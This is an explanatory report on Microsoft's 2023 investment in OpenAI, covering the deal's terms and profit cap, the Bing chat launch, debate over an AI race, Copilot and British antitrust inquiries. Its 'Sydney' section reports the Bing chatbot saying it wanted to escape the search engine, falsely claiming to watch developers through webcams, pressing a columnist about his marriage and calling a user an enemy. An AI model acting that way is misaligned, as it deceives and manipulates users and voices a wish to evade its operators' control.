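# Microsoft's 2023 investment in OpenAI

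## The deal of January 2023 and how it came about

In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest a further $10 billion in OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that had released the chatbot ChatGPT less than two months earlier. That brought Microsoft's total since 2019 to about $13 billion. In return Microsoft got a capped share of OpenAI's profits, an exclusive licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, and the role of OpenAI's only cloud supplier. It got no seat on OpenAI's board. The companies published few of these terms at the time. More became public through press reports, a British merger inquiry and a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk. The lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Competition authorities in Britain, the EU and the United States have examined the power the deal gave Microsoft, and the two companies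 rewrote much of it in 2025 and 2026.

### OpenAI and its need for computers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated aim is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all areas, benefits all of humanity. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise that much and still put its mission first. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a cap, which OpenAI negotiated with each of them, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected later caps to be lower. The arrangement lasted until October 2025, when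 OpenAI replaced it with a public benefit corporation and conventional equity.

Much of the planned spending was for compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, a report from the Musk trial, quotes OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever as saying, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the British merger regulator's decision on the deal, explains that ordinary processors cannot handle the size of these models or the volume of training data. Developers need large numbers of specialised accelerator chips, networked in data centres to work on the same calculation in parallel. A laboratory without such data centres has to rent them, and the main companies with enough to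 rent out were Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. In return it received a commercial licence and the exclusive right to provide OpenAI's cloud computing through Azure, its cloud business. Court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire show that fear of Google played a part. A month before the deal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had written that he was "very, very worried" by Google's lead in training models. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, wanted the company to build its own AI instead. In March 2021 Microsoft committed up to $2 billion more, which neither company disclosed until January 2023.

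### Why Microsoft went further

By April 2022 Microsoft was preparing a third investment, several times larger than the first two combined. That month its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reported that Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about the email in court in May 2026. According to Oninvest's *New details of the trial against OpenAI*, IBM's mistake in the early personal computer business was a contract that let Microsoft keep the rights to the software it wrote for IBM and do business with other PC makers. As that software spread throughout the industry, Microsoft replaced IBM at its center. In 2022 Microsoft risked ending up in IBM's position, paying for the machines while a smaller partner kept the more important part of the business.

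Nadella described the investment as a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it would have to divert scarce computing resources from its own AI teams. It was also handing much of its core development to an outside company and, in his words, "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He therefore insisted on terms that would give Microsoft access to the intellectual property from the partnership and let it keep building knowledge of its own.

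Nadella gave that explanation four years later, when Microsoft was on trial and he had an obvious interest in stressing the risk it had taken. The email is better evidence because he wrote it before the lawsuit, seven months before ChatGPT came out. The two companies had been negotiating since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, although Microsoft signed the deal at the height of the excitement over it.

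Microsoft wanted OpenAI to produce sales as well as research. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, testified that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told her that a $100 million revenue target was important for securing further investment from Microsoft. Altman told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see that figure to justify the next round. OpenAI's revenue in 2022 was only about $35 million, according to sources cited in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023). Either the target measured something other than that year's sales, or Microsoft invested even though OpenAI had missed it.

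### The announcement and the press reports

On 23 January 2023 the two companies each published a short statement. OpenAI (2023) announced a "multi-year, multi-billion dollar investment" from Microsoft. It said it was still a capped-profit company under its nonprofit, and that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for its research, products and API, the paid interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Microsoft called the deal the "third phase" of the partnership and added that each company could commercialise the technology independently. Neither statement gave the amount, Microsoft's share of the profits or the length of the contract.

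When GeekWire asked about Microsoft's silence, a spokesperson replied that the deal was not financially material to the company's business. Materiality is the test for whether a company must disclose information to American investors. GeekWire noted that an acquisition at the reported price would have been Microsoft's fourth-largest.

The reported price was $10 billion, a figure that had appeared two weeks earlier in Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* (2023), along with most of the numbers still quoted about the deal. Semafor reported that Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recouped its investment. After that, Microsoft would get 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%, with a profit cap that varied between groups of investors. Semafor also reported that the funding would value OpenAI at $29 billion. Mathews and Kahn, writing in *Fortune* the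 next day, instead attached that valuation to a separate sale in which venture capitalists were buying shares from OpenAI employees.

It was also unclear how much of the $10 billion was cash. Fortune (2023) reported that an undisclosed part of Microsoft's money came as Azure credits. Semafor expected OpenAI to spend most of the investment on Microsoft's cloud anyway, but could not establish whether that spending would count towards repaying Microsoft.

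The Competition and Markets Authority later confirmed the reported $10 billion, the date and the running total of $13 billion. It also confirmed that Microsoft's return was capped at a multiple of its investment. But it removed many commercial details from the published decision at the companies' request, and neither the 75% nor the 49% appears there. Those two figures still rest on the press reports of January 2023 and on people who spoke to reporters afterwards.

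The 49% figure has caused the most confusion, because Semafor called it a "stake" and many readers took it to mean that Microsoft owned nearly half of OpenAI. Microsoft had a right to a percentage of whatever profits OpenAI paid out, until it had received a fixed sum. An ordinary shareholder with 49% of a company has 49% of the votes and a claim on 49% of its value for as long as it holds the shares. Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it’s not an OpenAI shareholder*, trace the arrangement to OpenAI's structure, since a capped-profit company inside a nonprofit could not simply sell half of itself.

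On 8 December 2023, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw said the company "does not own any portion of OpenAI" and was entitled only to a share of profit distributions, according to *Microsoft says it does not own any portion of OpenAI* (2023), a Reuters report in The Daily Star. OpenAI changed its website to make the same point, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Redefines Relationship With Microsoft On Updated Website*. Regulators had just begun asking whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, so both companies had a motive to describe the relationship this way. The description of the contract was accurate, but it left open how much influence Microsoft had by other means.

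### What Microsoft stood to receive

Fortune (2023), whose reporters had seen OpenAI documents, published the most detailed account of the payout on 11 January 2023. The "first close partners", probably some of the earliest investors, would get their principal back first. Microsoft would then receive 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. Microsoft could make at most $92 billion, and the venture capitalists buying employees' shares could make up to $150 billion.

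These figures and Semafor's 49% allow a rough calculation, assuming that OpenAI pays out all its profits, that no partners are paid before Microsoft, and that the $92 billion cap is fixed. Microsoft would recover its $13 billion when OpenAI's cumulative profit reached about $17.3 billion (13 ÷ 0.75). It would then receive 49 cents of each additional dollar. The remaining $79 billion would take another $161 billion of profit (79 ÷ 0.49), so Microsoft would reach its cap when OpenAI had made a total of nearly $179 billion.

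| OpenAI's cumulative profit | Microsoft's total receipts | Multiple of the $13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | 0.6 |
| $17.3 billion | $13 billion | 1.0 |
| $50 billion | $29 billion | 2.2 |
| $100 billion | $53.5 billion | 4.1 |
| $179 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 |

In January 2023, even the outcome in the top row was a remote prospect. According to the same documents, OpenAI expected to lose more than $508 million in 2022, on costs of about $544.5 million.

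The $92 billion figure made headlines again in May 2026, for example in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026), after Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella about a memo that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had sent to the company's board in January 2023. Fortune had published it before the deal closed. The trial showed that Microsoft's directors had also been given the figure, and that the cap rose over time, which Fortune had not reported.

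Luciano-Adams (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the contract term for the $92 billion was "target redemption amount", and that this amount would rise with inflation and, from 2025, by a further 20% a year until Microsoft had received it in full. If OpenAI paid nothing out in the meantime, four increases of 20% would multiply the target by 2.07, to more than $190 billion before any adjustment for inflation. The table above therefore understates what Microsoft could have received if profits came late, as everyone expected.

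A cap that grows by a fifth each year is weak, and the nonprofit bore the cost because it was to receive whatever was left after the investors had reached their targets. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, calculated that OpenAI would have had to generate $275 billion to meet every target. The nonprofit's own target made up $6.08 billion of that, or about 2.2%, and Microsoft's was some 15 times as large. Schizer's comparison leaves out the nonprofit's claim on everything beyond the $275 billion, which was the point of the capped-profit design and, in a very good outcome, could have been worth more than all the targets combined. But he also objected, correctly, that each annual increase for the investors reduced that remainder and delayed when the nonprofit would receive any of it.

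In a July 2019 email about the first investment, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap on returns was larger than 90% of public companies and so hardly "terribly constraining". Hood also thought that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from any capped return. In court, Nadella responded to the $92 billion figure by saying that the result could as easily have been zero. Given OpenAI's accounts in 2022, that was a fair description of the risk, although Microsoft could count on getting some of its money back as cloud revenue regardless of OpenAI's profits.

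### The other terms

Two contracts, the 2023 agreements, governed the partnership. One covered joint development and commercialisation and had a term of about eight years, to 2030. The other covered the ownership and governance of OpenAI's capped-profit company. The Competition and Markets Authority gives the fullest public account of both.

Microsoft's licence was exclusive in that no third company could have the same rights. OpenAI kept identical rights, and both companies could sell products based on the technology, subject to restrictions. This was a better position for OpenAI than under the 2019 contracts, which made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising the partnership's results. Each company also owed the other a revenue share, a percentage of its sales from commercial use of OpenAI's technology. This was separate from Microsoft's profit share and did not depend on OpenAI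 making a profit.

The licence did not extend to AGI. Under this AGI clause, Microsoft would have lost access to later models if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached AGI. The nonprofit's directors could therefore have ended the most valuable part of the deal. In an account of the trial, however, Luciano-Adams reports that Musk's lawyer said the 2023 terms gave Microsoft access to AGI as well. The lawyer was probably wrong, because the regulator, which had examined the agreements, describes AGI as carved out of the licence, and the Piedmont Exedra, which also covered Nadella's testimony, dates Microsoft's rights to post-AGI technology to the 2025 restructuring.

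OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure and buy a series of dedicated supercomputers that Microsoft agreed to build. Microsoft was thus OpenAI's investor, exclusive cloud provider and equipment supplier. The two companies began to loosen this exclusivity publicly only in January 2025.

Microsoft's formal say in running OpenAI was much smaller. A managing entity wholly owned by the nonprofit set the capped-profit company's strategy and ran it day to day, and OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft never used its right under the 2019 and 2021 contracts to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. It had a greater presence among OpenAI's staff, where it could place 20 of its own full-time engineers during the first three years and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. This addressed Nadella's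 worry about self-sufficiency, since a licence to a model is worth less to a company whose own staff do not know how to build one.

Microsoft also had approval rights over what the contracts called "Major Decisions". An OpenAI memo from June 2019, one of the court filings GeekWire examined, lists changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. Approval required a majority of the limited partners (the outside investors), weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it had a veto. The regulator concluded in 2025 that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not decide it, and describes the corresponding votes in the 2023 agreements as typical protections for a financial investor. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate deals executive, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI, and that its approval rights covered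 turning the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI therefore needed Microsoft's consent to give up its capped-profit structure in 2025.

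## Bing, Copilot and fears of an AI race, February to November 2023

Fifteen days after announcing its investment, Microsoft released its first major consumer product built on OpenAI's newest technology. On 7 February 2023 it opened a limited preview of a new version of Bing, its search engine, with a chat window that answered questions in prose and drafted emails, travel plans and quizzes. Microsoft (2023) said that the new Bing ran on an unnamed OpenAI model "more powerful than ChatGPT".

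On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable language model at the time. Microsoft confirmed the same day that Bing had been using GPT-4 all along, as most people had assumed, according to GeekWire. Virtualization Review's *GPT-4, Powering New Bing, 'Surpasses ChatGPT in Its Advanced Reasoning Capabilities'* (2023) quotes the confirmation, which told users of the preview that they had "already experienced an early version of this powerful model". Microsoft had therefore made GPT-4 available to the public five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name.

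### How Bing joined a language model to search

Microsoft used a set of techniques it called Prometheus to combine a language model with a search engine. A language model used alone can write a fluent answer, but what it learned in training goes out of date, and it cannot reliably identify the source of a fact. A search engine provides current pages and links, but users have to read the pages themselves.

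Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the product's safety measures, describes how Bing answered questions. When a user typed a question, Bing ran one or more web searches. It then sent the model the question, the recent conversation, the text of the top search results and a "metaprompt", Microsoft's standing instructions on how the model should behave. The model wrote an answer from these, and Bing added links to the pages the model had used. Separate programs called classifiers checked prompts and answers for harmful content, and could block an answer or steer the user to another topic.

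Microsoft called the use of search results "grounding". Grounding made answers more current and easier to check, but the model could still add claims that appeared in none of the pages. Microsoft's early tests suggested that this happened more often with calculations, financial data, exact dates and prices. The launch demonstration contained mistakes, as Fortune reported a week later. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, Microsoft said it planned to send the model four times as much search data for questions about, for example, figures in financial reports. It also said that 71% of users' ratings of the AI-written answers were positive.

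### "Sydney"

The chat window caused more trouble than the search answers. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, published a long conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the chatbot insisting that Roose was unhappily married and claiming to a reporter at The Verge that it had watched Microsoft's developers through their webcams. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes another exchange in which the chatbot called a user an enemy and asked the person to stop talking to it.

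In its post on the first week, Microsoft gave two likely causes for the strange replies. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It also tended to match the user's tone, so emotional or hostile messages could draw similar replies. Both explanations are plausible because Bing sent the recent conversation back to the model with each new question, so the model based each reply partly on earlier ones, including the strange ones.

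On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five turns per session, a turn being one question and one reply, and 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Microsoft said that most people found what they wanted within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. By 7 March it had raised the limits to eight turns per session and 120 a day, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023).

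Short sessions gave the model less time to drift but did not fix the underlying problem or explain why Microsoft had released it in that state. Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could have exposed the problem. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, told Axios that month. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes the remark as an example of companies testing products on their customers when they should have kept those products in the laboratory until they were safe.

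Mehdi had a point about scale, since no test team can reproduce millions of conversations, but this particular problem had already been reported. Fortune found that on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India had complained on a Microsoft support forum about hostile replies from a Bing chatbot called Sydney. According to Futurism's *Beta Busted*, Microsoft then told the site that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature "based on earlier models" that it had begun testing more than a year before. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian tests at the launch, which it thought fell short of the company's own principle of transparency. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had said that its researchers and engineers thoroughly assessed the technology before release.

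### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

The complaints from India later became part of a more serious allegation. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review powerful new models before either company released them. In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021, well before any regulator required them. Models that crossed agreed capability thresholds triggered a review, and GPT-4 had been through one.

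In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times that the board had rarely slowed anything down. He gave the example of a version of Bing that Microsoft had quietly tested in India in 2022. According to the Times article, which the NZ Herald carried, some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft began the test without the board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied the allegation and that it was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo made in the Times article.

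Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, which is weaker evidence than a document or a board member's account. However, the dates are consistent with his claim. Microsoft wrote in its safety document that it began exploring GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, so it had the model by the time the complaint from India appeared in November. Its statement about "earlier models" suggests that the India test did not use GPT-4, but is too vague to rule out an early version. Microsoft also mentioned a review of GPT-4 in its response to the summit, but gave no date for it, so the review does not settle the matter. Microsoft's account of the procedure and the central part of Kokotajlo's complaint could both be true if the board met after the test in India but before the launch in February 2023.

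At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified about a safety board, but apparently about a different model. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board, and when a lawyer asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a faster successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, when questioning Schizer, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

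In one account, a trial report reposted by the website Sarkari Forms, former OpenAI director Tasha McCauley says that Altman misled people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review before its launch in India. The account may mix up two separate episodes, a Microsoft test in 2022 and an OpenAI release a year later, so it is poor evidence for what happened in 2022.

### Did the deal speed up a race?

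Critics of the partnership feared that it would push AI companies to release powerful systems before understanding them. Each company has a reason to cut testing short if it expects a rival to launch first. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called this "a race to the bottom" in an article published by the institute.

Nadella's own remarks lent support to fears of an AI race. On the day of the Bing launch, he told The Verge that he hoped Google would "come out and show that they can dance", and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before, although only a small group of testers could use it. Bard's promotional material wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which an observatory in Chile had taken. Shares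 in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 8% after Reuters reported the error, reducing its market value by about $100 billion, according to Fortune. Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

On 22 March, eight days after the release of GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and described an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not reliably control. Signatories included Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. The letter shows how widely experts shared the fear, but because it addressed every laboratory, it is not independent evidence that the Microsoft deal was responsible for the race.

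OpenAI had the same worry. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), the safety report published with the model, discusses "acceleration risk", the danger that releasing GPT-4 would lower safety standards across the industry and bring more powerful systems sooner. OpenAI hired forecasters to estimate how different ways of releasing the model would affect that risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter publicity campaign than the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. OpenAI did not wait the six months, and Microsoft had already presented GPT-4 to the press before OpenAI published the advice about publicity.

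Google was alarmed by ChatGPT before Microsoft made its deal, which is evidence against blaming the deal for the race. The New York Times reported in December 2022, a month before Microsoft signed, that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. ChatGPT was free, it attracted users faster than almost any earlier product, and anyone could see that it might replace some searches. Google had also been developing large language models for years, and would very probably have released a chatbot in 2023 even if Microsoft had invested nothing.

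Microsoft had also feared falling behind before the deal. Scott, its technology chief, testified that he had proposed investing in OpenAI's for-profit arm to stay competitive, according to *Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026). His testimony agrees with his 2019 email about Google's lead. Microsoft believed Google was already winning the race, so the investment was as much a result of competition as a cause of it.

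OpenAI's defenders can also point to the delay before GPT-4's release as evidence that the company was not racing at any cost. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and, by its own account in the system card, spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching it. Bing weakens this defence, because its public preview used an early version of GPT-4 for the last five weeks of that period. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly with GPT-4 in Bing, because reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft went ahead, according to The Tribune's summary of the report, *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*.

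If that report is right, it is the best evidence that the partnership made AI development less cautious. Both companies had the right to release products built on GPT-4, and Microsoft, which had the stronger commercial reason to hurry, set the release date.

This finding still concerns the partnership since 2019 more than the $10 billion. Microsoft was already working with GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, under the earlier contracts. Money promised in January 2023 cannot have paid for a model that OpenAI finished training five months earlier. If the new investment accelerated anything, it was the models OpenAI trained afterwards, and no one can measure how much later they would have come without it.

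The events of early 2023 suggest a narrower conclusion, that Microsoft affected when Google acted, perhaps by weeks or months. ChatGPT had already alarmed Google, and the prospect of a Microsoft search engine built on a better model added time pressure. Google announced Bard one day before the Bing event, which looks like an attempt to get ahead of it. This timing is little evidence of whether Google would have acted at all without Microsoft, and a hurried announcement does not necessarily mean a less safe product. Bard's famous error was a wrong fact about a telescope, and Google did not release the chatbot to the general public until six weeks after the announcement.

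### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft expected to make more money from office software than from search. On 16 March 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4, it announced Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft (2023) described it as combining large language models with the Microsoft 365 apps and the customer's own calendar, emails, chats, documents and meetings. It worked on the same principle as Bing, but used a company's files instead of web pages. An employee could ask it for a summary of a missed meeting, or a first draft of a proposal based on last year's.

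Microsoft took longer to release Copilot, testing it with selected companies for months before putting it on general sale to large organisations on 1 November 2023. It cost $30 per user per month on top of an existing Microsoft 365 subscription, which nearly doubled the bill for customers on the common $36 E3 plan. Customers at first had to buy at least 300 licences, at a minimum cost of $108,000 a year. Sixteen days after sales began, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and customers learned how much Copilot depended on OpenAI, which Microsoft did not run.

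Copilot sales grew more slowly than the attention of 2023 had suggested. In January 2026 Nadella told investors that Microsoft had sold 15 million Copilot seats, about 3% of its more than 450 million paid business seats for Microsoft 365. At the original list price they would bring in $5.4 billion a year, though large customers usually negotiate discounts.

By then Copilot, the product for which Microsoft most needed a second supplier, no longer relied on OpenAI alone. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering models from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, in Copilot's research assistant and in its tool for building custom agents. Microsoft said that OpenAI's latest models would continue to power Copilot and that customers could turn on Anthropic's as an option.

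## Antitrust inquiries in Britain, the EU and the United States, 2023 to 2026

Under merger law, competition authorities can generally review a deal only if it changes who controls a company. The 2023 agreements gave Microsoft no seat on OpenAI's board, no ordinary shares and only limited votes. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its money and all of its cloud computing, and a company that dependent on one supplier may have to do what the supplier wants. Authorities in Britain, Germany and the EU had to decide whether this dependence amounted to legal control and, if so, when Microsoft had acquired it. All three concluded they could not review the deal as a merger.

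### Levels of control in British law

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can decide that policy in practice, and legal control if it holds a controlling interest. "Policy" means a company's behaviour in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals. There is no sharp line between the first two levels, so the CMA looks at how a relationship works in practice as well as at the contracts.

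A move from one level of control to the next counts as a new merger if the target's UK turnover or the companies' combined share of supply is large enough. The CMA normally has four months to act from the merger or from when it learns the material facts, whichever is later.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) believes that Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI with its first investment in 2019. The CMA did not investigate then because the AI sector was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. On 1 February 2023, nine days after announcing its new investment, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note. The CMA again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft had probably held material influence since 2019 and the new agreements had not changed that.

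The $10 billion investment escaped review in Britain partly because Microsoft had already made a much smaller one. By 2023 it was too late for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to review Microsoft's material influence over OpenAI, and the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

### Microsoft's part in the crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as directors. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the public announcement.

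Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI research laboratory. On 20 November a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The next morning Microsoft's Kevin Scott publicly confirmed that the company would hire any of them who wanted to join. That evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and new directors would replace most of the board.

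Microsoft's licence made its job offers more threatening to the board, because the staff could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. In an interview published on 21 November, Nadella said that if OpenAI disappeared the next day, Microsoft would have the people, the computers, the data and "all of the rights to continue the innovation". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) later quoted the remark in its staff study, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

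The crisis led the CMA to look at the partnership again. On 8 December 2023 it invited comments on whether the partnership, or changes to it, had created a merger. In its decision, the CMA said Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return gave reason to think that Microsoft's control over OpenAI had increased.

After examining both companies' internal documents, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors afterwards, dealing mainly with Altman and other senior staff. Microsoft actively supported Altman's return, and the CMA accepted that he might not have been reinstated without this support. But OpenAI's executives and employees had organised the petition and also put heavy pressure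 on the board. Microsoft had a say, through Altman, in choosing the new directors, but the CMA found that its role was not decisive.

Altman's dismissal is strong evidence against control, since Microsoft learned of it only at the last minute, which would be very unlikely if it controlled OpenAI. His return is harder to judge. The CMA treats the staff's petition as a separate source of pressure, but Microsoft's job offers made it much less risky for the staff to threaten to resign. Still, de facto control requires the ability to decide OpenAI's commercial policy, which is different from helping to overturn one decision in an emergency.

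### Money, compute and licences

The CMA also found that, outside the crisis, Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior management despite having few formal rights, and had used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over commercial policy. This influence had limits. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board in December 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten by January 2025, most of them independent. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft's money in October 2024, when it raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft.

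Microsoft could put more direct pressure on OpenAI through compute. The CMA found that Microsoft's control over the supply of compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. Microsoft had relaxed part of its exclusivity by the time of the decision, but the CMA still thought Microsoft could use compute to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

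The evidence on licensing is more mixed. In the first half of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft discussed a possible collaboration between OpenAI and a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. Much of this passage is removed from the published decision, and the remaining text does not show whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

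Apple also approached OpenAI in the first half of 2023 about adding ChatGPT features to its devices. Microsoft cited the resulting partnership as proof of OpenAI's independence. But Microsoft seems to have been content with the deal, so the partnership does not show what would have happened if Microsoft had objected. ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI launched in August 2023, is better evidence of independence because, by Microsoft's own account, it directly targeted Microsoft's existing business customers.

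### OpenAI changes its account

OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. OpenAI stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. Microsoft, however, acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. This did Microsoft little harm, because the CMA could no longer review influence acquired in 2019, and if Microsoft already had that influence then, the 2023 agreements could not have created it.

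In September 2024 OpenAI gave a very different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, with examples of how Microsoft had used what the CMA calls "potential levers". The public version of the decision does not name the five inputs. OpenAI added that it wanted to honour the commercial bargain Microsoft had struck when it first invested.

OpenAI had reasons to give both accounts. In December 2023, shortly after the crisis, it would have wanted to look independent. By the autumn of 2024 it was seeking more compute and preparing a restructuring that would need Microsoft's consent, and a regulator's interest in Microsoft's power could help it in those negotiations. OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its position in the restructuring to gain more influence. The companies' internal documents are more reliable than either submission, since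 most date from before their interests in the inquiry diverged. The documents support much of OpenAI's later account. After both companies had played down one set of consent provisions in the contracts, the CMA found "numerous" relevant instances in the documents.

### The decision of March 2025

On 5 March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI had found other investors, obtained compute elsewhere and pursued business with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. Because Microsoft had not gone from material influence to control, the CMA had no merger to review.

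Before clearing a merger, the CMA must find that it does not threaten a substantial loss of competition. It never reached that question here, so its decision was not a clearance. It had been concerned that Microsoft might restrict rivals' access to OpenAI's models, especially rivals in cloud computing and office software, where Microsoft was already strong. It had also asked whether losing OpenAI as a customer would harm other cloud companies. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, wrote that the decision should not be read as giving the partnership "a clean bill of health", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*.

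The result also depended on when the CMA decided. It judged the partnership "in its current form" and gave particular weight to the changes of January 2025, which reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft for compute. It did not say separately whether Microsoft had controlled OpenAI before those changes. *Open and shut?*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA affected the partnership without establishing that it had jurisdiction.

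*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023), the CMA's public case page, dates the launch to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March. The formal inquiry lasted one day, and the previous 15 months counted as preliminary work.

Critics blamed politics for the outcome. In January 2025 the British government, which wanted regulators to do more for economic growth, had removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, became interim chair. Rosa Curling of Foxglove, a digital rights group, told the BBC that the CMA had sat on the case for over a year and then, within weeks of Gurr's appointment, "decided everything was absolutely fine all along". She accused large technology companies of persuading the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

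When the BBC asked for a response, the CMA pointed to Bamford's explanation that the inquiry had taken so long because the partnership kept changing. The BBC noted that the CMA had reached similar decisions on other AI partnerships in 2024, while Bokkerink was still in charge.

The timing fits both explanations, because Gurr's appointment and the new compute terms came in January 2025. The CMA's published reasoning follows from the legal test and does not depend on the government's growth policy. But the CMA has discretion in deciding when high influence becomes control, and Macfarlanes thought the regulator may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review. Curling's account is wrong in one respect, since the CMA did not find that everything was fine.

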